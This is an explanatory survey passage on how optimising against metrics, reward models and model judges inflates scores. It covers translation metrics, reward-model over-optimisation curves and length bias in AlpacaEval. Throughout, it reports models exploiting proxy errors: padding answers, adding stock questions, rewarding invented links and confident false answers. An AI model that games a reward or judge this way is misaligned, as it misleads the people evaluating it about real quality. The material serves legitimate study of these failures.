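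The most direct check was a human evaluation of Chinese-to-English translations. Four bilingual people each rated 100 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), without knowing which model wrote each translation. The average rating rose from 4.86 for the original ALMA to 5.16 with CPO. The CPO version was rated higher on 37.5% of the sentences and the original on 22.2%, with ties on the rest. Over 400 sentences, that difference is too large to be chance.

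CPO had lowered BLEU on this direction by 2.2 points, from 25.46 to 23.23, so BLEU ranked the two models in the opposite order from the human raters, while the neural metrics ranked them in the same order. But the test covers only one of the ten directions. BLEU fell most in translations out of English, by 3.8 points for German and 6.1 for Czech, and nobody rated those translations. The raters also didn't see the human references, so the experiment doesn't settle whether ALMA's translations deserved the higher scores the metrics gave them over those references.

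### Changing the candidate translations

The drop in BLEU depends on where the training pairs come from. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the experiment with the same model, source sentences and training settings, but varied the candidates the metric chose from. Their main overlap score was chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. The table shows translations out of English, with XCOMET choosing the pairs.

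| Training | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Imitation of the winners from all three sources | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, all three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO, without the human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, only ALMA's own translations | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| CPO, only ALMA's own translations, adjusted | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

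Including human references among the candidates made ALMA's output less similar to human references. The effect was clearer when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used chrF to choose the pairs, so that the reference always won because it matches itself perfectly. CPO then lowered chrF from 49.49 to 42.50, while training the model to imitate the same winners raised it slightly, to 50.30. The drop must therefore come from the term in CPO that pushes winner and loser apart. One possible reason is that the human text differs from ALMA's in so many ways that training on the contrast moves the model away from its own fluent translations without teaching it to write like the human.

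For the last two rows, ALMA wrote 50 translations of each sentence, and the researchers paired one that scored above its usual translation with one that scored below. In the adjusted version, the losers scored about 10% below ALMA's usual translation and the winners about 5% above it. This matched the gains from the original recipe on both neural metrics, but lost only 0.4 points of chrF instead of 1.8. (They found the best adjustment by comparing results on the same test set, so it may do slightly less well elsewhere.)

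The neural metrics could therefore have risen without most of the loss of overlap. This weakens the claim that BLEU falls because better translations use different words, since some of the fall came from pairing human and machine text. The result doesn't show which model translates best, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had no human ratings.

### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the general problem metric interference, or MINT. It occurs when developers use the same or related metrics both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. The interference is direct if they use the metric to select among finished translations, and indirect if the metric affects the model's weights, whether they use it to filter the training data or to choose preference pairs as in CPO. Several of the researchers, including the first author,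 work at Unbabel.

They tested indirect interference by training a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translations chosen from a pool of 10 million. Each run used a different metric to choose the translations, except for one run that chose them at random. From English to Chinese, the models trained on metric-chosen data got better neural scores than the one trained on random data, except that BLEURT fell from 59.71 to 59.05 on the data XCOMET chose. On each metric used to choose data, the best score went to the model trained on that metric's choices. BLEU also rose, from 21.70 to as much as 26.16. The improvement over random data therefore looks real, but the scores can't show which metric chose the best data.

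Direct interference had stronger effects. A translation model called Tower-v2 wrote 20 candidates for each sentence. A metric compared each candidate with the others, as if they were references, and the candidate with the best overall score became the output. This procedure is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. These are the results from English to Chinese:

| Output of Tower-v2 (7B) | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
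|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, always taking the likeliest next token | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| Chosen from 20 by COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| Chosen from 20 by BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

For this language pair, selection by COMET raised COMET scores and lowered BLEURT scores, and selection by BLEURT did the reverse. In the other three directions tested, the neural metrics rose together whichever was used for selection, so a developer comparing them would have seen no sign of a problem.

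Pombal and colleagues looked at individual sentences as well as averages. When they compared the 7B model with a 70B version, an improvement that involved no metric, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the sentences. With selection by COMET instead, that share fell to about 63%, and many sentences scored higher on COMET but lower on chrF. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average, a gap that would normally mean people prefer the higher-scoring system 95% of the time. Selection by BLEURT also inflated COMET, though by less, which casts doubt on the usual precaution of grading with a metric not used in training.

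CPO lowered BLEU by 4.8 points in translation out of English, close to the 4.3 points by which COMET selection lowered it here, whereas filtering the training data raised BLEU. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to be worse than indirect, but on this measure preference training looks more like selection than filtering. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and test sets differ.

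Human ratings come from the 2024 WMT competition. Automatic metrics ranked one entry, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to select its output, first on all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first on all of them. On English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues also compared this entry with GPT-4, which people had rated best. For the same lead in human ratings over a weaker system, the Tower entry's COMET scores were inflated in the same way as in the comparison with chrF.

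### MINTADJUST: predicting what the score should have been

MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, replaces the inflated score with an estimate based on other metrics. For the Tower-v2 entry, it works as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output, such as Tower-v2 without the selection step.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
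3. Train a regression model, here a random forest of 1,000 small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Score the translations under evaluation with the four other metrics and use the prediction in place of the real COMET score.
5. Average the predictions to get a score for each system.

In an invented example, a selected translation has a COMET score of 90, but ordinary translations that match it on the four other scores usually get 87. MINTADJUST would count the translation's score as 87. The method needs no human ratings, though Pombal and colleagues used them to test it.

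The test compared the Tower-v2 entry with every other system. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value for the hypothesis that one is better than the other, and the same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so a metric does well when its scores support the hypothesis about as strongly as the human ratings do. The average over all pairs is called soft pairwise accuracy.

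| | Tower-v2 against all systems | Tower-v2 against GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

COMET did at least as well as the other metrics, even though the Tower entry had used it to select translations. Switching to another single metric would therefore not have helped. The correction adds almost nothing over all the pairs and 0.7 percentage points against the strongest systems. All the scores are much lower in the second column, where the comparisons matter most for deciding which system is best.

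A version of MINTADJUST that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866 over all the pairs. Pombal and colleagues tried many combinations on the same human ratings, so the best result probably overstates how well the method works. Simply rescaling and averaging the same metrics for each translation gave 0.846, which suggests that much of the gain came from the choice of metrics and not from the regression.

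Whatever its settings, MINTADJUST's prediction will also be inflated if the selected translations benefit from an error that the other metrics share, because those metrics will be inflated too. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that combining many metrics dilutes the error. They did not test the method on preference-trained models, and say the field lacks the human ratings to do so.

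### Explaining a lower BLEU in 2026

Developers still train and grade with the same metrics. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, trained a 7B Qwen model to decide when to look up information, such as an idiom's meaning or an institution's usual name, before translating. They used GRPO, the algorithm from the BLEU-reward experiments. COMET and a model judge each supplied half of the quality reward. The table shows their English-to-German results on texts that require background knowledge. MQM here is an error score from a model judge, and values closer to zero are better.

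| Model | BLEU | COMET | Judge, no reference | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, always looks things up | 38.18 | 0.836 | 0.880 | −7.54 |
| GRPO, never looks things up | 36.21 | 0.831 | 0.878 | −7.14 |
| GRPO, always looks things up | 36.12 | 0.838 | 0.884 | −6.86 |
| GRPO, decides for itself | 36.84 | 0.857 | 0.917 | −5.98 |

The supervised model has the highest BLEU score, and the model that decides for itself scores best on every other measure. Li and colleagues explain that their reward did not include BLEU, whereas imitation favours the wording of the references. They therefore put most weight on COMET and the model judges.

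The explanation is plausible, but the scores the paper emphasises are not independent of the training. COMET and the reference-free judge were part of the reward. The MQM score was not, but it comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the default judge throughout the paper. Of the scores in the table, only BLEU is separate from what the model trained on, and it favours the supervised baseline. The main results include no human ratings that could settle the disagreement.

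BLEU does support the paper's central claim, that a model should learn when to look things up. Among the three GRPO models, the one that decides for itself when to do so has the highest BLEU score in all five of the paper's main test settings, although its lead from English to German is less than one point. The three models learned from nearly the same reward and differ mainly in when they look things up, so the comparison is not between a model that imitated references and one that did not. The lead over the other two GRPO models is therefore better supported than the lead over the supervised baseline.

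## Reward models: a score that keeps rising after the answers get worse

The translation studies compared a model before and after training, or with and without selection by a metric. Stiennon and colleagues instead tested what happens as developers optimise harder for the same score. Using the Reddit posts, they trained a series of models with reinforcement learning against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty β for moving away from the supervised baseline. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the references.

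Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model kept predicting higher win rates, but labellers' actual preference for the summaries fell behind the prediction and then dropped. One over-optimised model, with a KL divergence of 250 from the baseline, wrote summaries that still gave the rough gist of the post but that Stiennon and colleagues describe as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies.

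Tests of the later reward models revealed errors that training could exploit. The 6.7B reward model handled some changes of meaning well. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, a change that ROUGE can miss, it scored the original higher about 97% of the time. It was less reliable on edits that labellers had made to improve a summary when those edits also shortened it. It scored the shorter version higher 66% of the time, while other labellers preferred that version 76% of the time. When the edits made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%. The 1.3B reward model also tended to overrate requests for advice. On posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the reference summary raised its score about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where such a question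 often belongs in the summary.

These errors do little harm when the reward model compares two ordinary summaries, but in reinforcement learning a model can learn to add length or a stock question to everything it writes.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human labels would take a great many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the labellers:

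1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and treated its score as the truth. They call it the gold model.
2. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher score always counted as the winner.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
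4. They optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score along the way.

They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The Reddit test selected summaries by ROUGE in the same way.

To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For a small change to a model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. Best-of-n selection doesn't alter the model, but it does alter which answers come out, and its KL divergence depends only on n:

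$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. This density is also the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, log n + (n − 1)·log u, over selected answers. The average of log u for these answers is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, assuming no two answers tie. This is 0.19 for n = 2 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

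Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R, set to 0 for the starting model, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant a describes the early gain and b how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n selection gives the following results:

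| Samples n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

True quality peaks at d = a/2b = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = a/b = 5. The first 16 samples provide almost four-fifths of the possible gain, so stopping well before the peak gives up little quality. The last row is far beyond the range of any experiment. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction for runs with up to 60,000.

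The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The curve is unreliable near d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

Values of d can't be compared directly between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at the same average reward, human labellers rated summaries from the two methods about equally, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the baseline.

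### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of 0. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the average true score is

$$s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(\text{true})}{\text{Var}(\text{true})+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, the true score keeps rising with the proxy score, but by half as much.

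Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models had lower values of b, which suggests that their scores stayed more accurate on unfamiliar answers. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once.

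The KL penalty, the usual protection against over-optimisation, did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who sets β still needs another measure of quality to find the best point on the curve.

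The main limitation is that the gold model's errors count as truth, so the experiment can't show over-optimisation against the mistakes of human labellers. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, and proxies may imitate another reward model more easily than people. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curves better than any particular stopping point.

### Grading with the other half of the data

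In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried a check that uses only existing human comparisons. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained chat models against the first reward model and scored the chat models' answers with both reward models.

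The reward model used in training and the held-out one gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust, and training against small ones eventually produced answers that a 52B reward model scored poorly.

The gap between the two scores reveals errors that come from one half of the data or one training run, such as a few careless labels, but not errors that both reward models make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the first score by 3.0, of which 1.0 is real improvement, 1.2 is an error that both models share, and 0.8 is an error of the first model alone. The held-out score then rises by 2.2, which leaves out the first model's own error but still includes the shared one. If further training lowers real quality by 0.5 and increases the shared error by 0.7, the held-out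 score still rises by 0.2.

Bai and colleagues warn that their two reward models may fail in the same way, and their data contain a likely example. The crowdworkers who compared answers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Splitting the data at random puts such choices in both halves, so both models could learn to reward invented links.

A stronger check is to ask people to compare versions of the model saved during training. When Bai and colleagues did this in a later run, the model improved considerably, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the difference arose because the reward model had scored a single answer at the end of a conversation written by other models, while in the human test the two models being compared wrote all of the assistant's turns. When the reward model scored the conversations from the human test,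 its predictions came closer to the crowdworkers' choices but did not fully match them.

### Fresh comparisons

If reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, one remedy is to collect new comparisons of the answers that the trained model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

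$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the gain from working in rounds. It cannot grow forever, since the curve is unreliable for very short distances.

Bai and colleagues tested the idea by training two chat models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons all came from an early model. The second's were drawn equally from the early model, best-of-n selection and models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so newer comparisons helped more than additional old ones. The newer comparisons were also harder to predict, as the final reward model matched people's choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early model and 67% of those from the newest models.

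### Over-optimisation under DPO

DPO trains on the comparisons directly and has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, the hinge loss from SLiC-HF, and a variant called IPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the references, so the win rates reflect GPT-4's choices rather than people's.

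With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low enough to let the models move far from the baseline, most of the 6.9B models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1B models began to over-optimise almost immediately.

IPO was the least affected, and its 6.9B models showed little or no decline. The DPO loss is −log σ(z), where z is the gap between winner and loser. This loss keeps falling as z grows, so training always favours a wider gap. IPO uses (z − 1)² instead, which penalises the model for going past a fixed gap.

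Another cause is that the comparisons leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the baseline gives A and B the same probability. One labeller preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody compared C with anything. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that gives them 49% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and writes C the other 98% of the time, even if C is nonsense. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three losses moved probability to sequences absent from the training data.

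Adding a correction for length to the DPO loss did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8B model and may have made it worse, so length was only part of the problem. The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n selection. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore clearer than its exact formula.

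### How many comparisons the optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons delay the decline, but not by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The reasoning treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of m draws is on average about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean when m is large. But finding the best answer requires comparisons, and M comparisons cover every pair among only about √(2M) answers. If K is smaller than log M, the model has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If K is larger than log M, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation.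 The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

In the test, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and used them to select from as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of labelled pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Because log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, the results for this proxy are stronger evidence that additional pairs bring sharply diminishing returns than that the peak follows √log M exactly. As M grows from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises only from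 2.5 to 3.6.

Similar curves also fit the results when noise changed a third of the labels. But no people labelled answers, and the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a model without training it. The peak is also measured with the gold score, which developers don't have for real tasks.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model's quality

Developers often compare reward models by the share of answer pairs in a fixed benchmark that each model orders correctly. Several of these experiments suggest that this share only weakly predicts answer quality after optimisation.

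Rafailov and colleagues came close to testing this. A DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model, because β log(π/π_sup) gives a score for any answer. They checked whether models whose scores ordered preference pairs more accurately also wrote summaries with higher win rates. They found little or no correlation for DPO and the SLiC-HF loss. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. A conventional reward model might behave differently, since it is separate from the model that writes the answers.

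Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons to withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data. They found only weak support for this, even though the same gold model supplied the held-out labels and the final grades, which should have made the loss a better predictor.

Average accuracy can also hide errors that matter a lot in training. Bai and colleagues' reward models reached 86% on a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers, on which people averaged 75% in other work. In all their most confident mistakes, the reward models scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work, where the answer with the much higher score claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their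 votes. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. That mistake counts as only one wrong pair on a benchmark, but reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores such answers highly can train the chat model to give confident false answers whenever it doesn't have the right one.

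## Model judges: length, style and family resemblance in automatic win rates

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a large reward model to follow optimisation from start to finish. Many developers similarly grade their finished models by win rates from a model judge, which is cheap and can handle any prompt. But the judge's choices also depend on an answer's length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing, and preference training can change all of these without making answers more useful.

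### AlpacaEval

The best-documented case is AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It has 805 instructions, which its developers chose to represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. For each instruction x, the model under test writes an answer z_m and a fixed baseline model writes an answer z_b. The baseline and the judge are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability f that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average:

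$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

A model that equals the baseline gets 50%. AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown a similar preference for long answers in the data the developers analysed. This was reasonable for an in-house development tool, but once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model makers could raise their rank by making their models wordier.

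Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by adding one sentence to the prompt, in which they asked the model either for as much detail as possible or for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. The length-controlled (LC) columns show their corrected win rate, explained in the derivation below.

| Model | Concise: win rate | Concise: LC | Standard: win rate | Standard: LC | Verbose: win rate | Verbose: LC |
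|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 23% to 64%, depending on that one sentence in the prompt. Claude 2.1 was level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 under the standard prompt, but a request for detail put it almost nine points ahead.

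The March 2024 leaderboard had the same problem. Among the models near the top, those that lost the most places under length control were open models with preference training.

| Model | Answer length relative to the baseline | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's Mistral, DPO, best of 16 samples | 1.28 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Contextual's Mistral, KTO (another preference method) | 1.23 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
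| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 23.6 | 38.1 |

The developers of the open models may not have meant to exploit the judge, since ordinary preference training makes answers longer even when nobody asks for length.

### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7B Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions, with the more upvoted answer as the winner. RLCD contains pairs of replies from a model that was prompted to write one better reply and one worse one.

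To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. If w_k is the share of all answers in bin k, the part of the gain that remains at equal length is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(\bar r_k^{\text{after}} - \bar r_k^{\text{before}})}{\bar r^{\text{after}} - \bar r^{\text{before}}}$$

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
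|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate over the supervised baseline, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight baseline samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

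The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable, because training lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained answers from both models. The run with the stronger KL penalty had more overlap, and its 15% is probably the better estimate. On Stack, the baseline's answers were already close to the length limit, so training had less room to lengthen them.

For the fifth row, the researchers replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|, where L is a target length. This reward ignores what an answer says, yet it gave nearly the same win rates as the learned one. The win rates come from AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may also favour longer answers. A developer who saw only these win rates could not tell whether a model had learned anything from the comparisons besides writing more.

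Length did not fully determine the win rates, however. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without a KL penalty, the length-only model averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, which would be unlikely under the baseline, so the model adds description instead. Some of the gain from length may therefore come from useful content.

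"A Long Way to Go" traces most of the increase in answer length to the reward models. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, but among eight answers to the same question, the reward had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and the ones they learned easily tended to be ones the longer answer had won. On Stack, it helped to remove pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting model wrote 148 tokens per answer, fewer than the supervised baseline, and beat the ordinary PPO model 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same balancing lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

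### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They model the log odds that the judge chooses the tested model's answer as a sum of three terms:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

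The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this pair of models. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and even a very large difference never counts as more than 1. In the instruction term, γ_x is how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values set how much that difficulty matters for each model.

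The researchers first estimate γ_x from all the models on the leaderboard. They then keep it fixed and fit the other values separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Each term changes sign when the two models swap places and is zero when a model is compared with itself, so the corrected result still behaves like a win rate, and the baseline scores 50%.

Setting the lengths equal makes the tanh zero and removes the length term:

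$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose that θ_m − θ_b = −0.5, φ = 1, the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and difficulty has no effect. The log odds are then −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26, a win rate of 56%. Removing the length term lowers the log odds to −0.5 and the win rate to 38%.

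The regression can separate the model term from the length term only because length differences vary between prompts. If a model's answers are longer by about the same amount every time, the data contain little information about the length coefficient φ. Dubois and colleagues also add a small penalty on large values of φ, because a developer could otherwise shorten weak answers so that the regression attributes their losses to length. In their test, a set of GPT-4 answers shortened this way had an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Length control raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

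Length control reduced the spread of win rates across the three verbosity prompts from about 25% of their average to 10%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for that rise is 0.07, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 38 models also range from weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer comparing two versions of one model can't assume the judge will rank them as reliably.

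### When the extra words are useful

Training may improve a model's answers by teaching it to include a missing step or a necessary warning, which also makes them longer. Length control removes that improvement along with any padding, because the length-controlled win rate estimates only the part of a model's advantage that does not come from writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes an evaluator wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. The same objection applies to the length correction that Stiennon and colleagues used on the Reddit summaries.

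The size of φ may also reflect quality. A model probably writes its longest answers where it has the most to say. If those are also its best answers, the regression counts the effect of their quality as an effect of length. In the verbosity test, Claude 2.1 lost seven points under the concise prompt even after length control. Either the correction misses part of the judge's bias, or the short answers left out something of value.

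The closer match with Chatbot Arena partly answers the objection, since removing a purely useful feature should have made the match worse. But Arena users also like length, and in the BLEU experiments choosing the longer answer agreed with 65% of their votes. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than users did, but it doesn't show that length should have no weight. Arena votes are also not a measure of helpfulness. Dubois and colleagues call them a "silver standard" and warn that internet users may respond to surface features more than to accuracy.

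An ordinary win rate includes the full effect of answer length, while a length-controlled win rate removes it, so the true value lies roughly between the two. If a preference-trained model improves on both, that is stronger evidence of real improvement than a gain on the ordinary win rate alone. Automatic win rates also have weaknesses besides length, since uninformative answers have obtained high ones.

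### Higher win rates without more knowledge

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges' preferences correlate with qualities they could check against known answers. They combined 19 existing tests, containing 152,380 items, into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They compared three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different set of example answers, before and after DPO. The judge scores come from Arena-Hard-Auto, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4.

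| Examples used for fine-tuning | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Each time, the judge score rose and the knowledge score fell. The margin of error is about 0.5 points for each knowledge score and 3.5 for each instruction-following score, so the losses in knowledge are probably real, but the changes in instruction following could be due to chance. Only the Magpie model became clearly safer. The Tulu model's judge score almost tripled, although none of its three test scores moved by more than one point.

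The knowledge losses are small, and a user who wants help with a letter may still be better off with the DPO version. Feuer and colleagues did not ask people to compare the answers, so their results don't rule out real improvements that the 19 tests miss. But the results undermine the common inference that a model with a higher win rate is more accurate. ORPO, another form of preference training, did better than DPO, though no method improved on the starting model in every respect.

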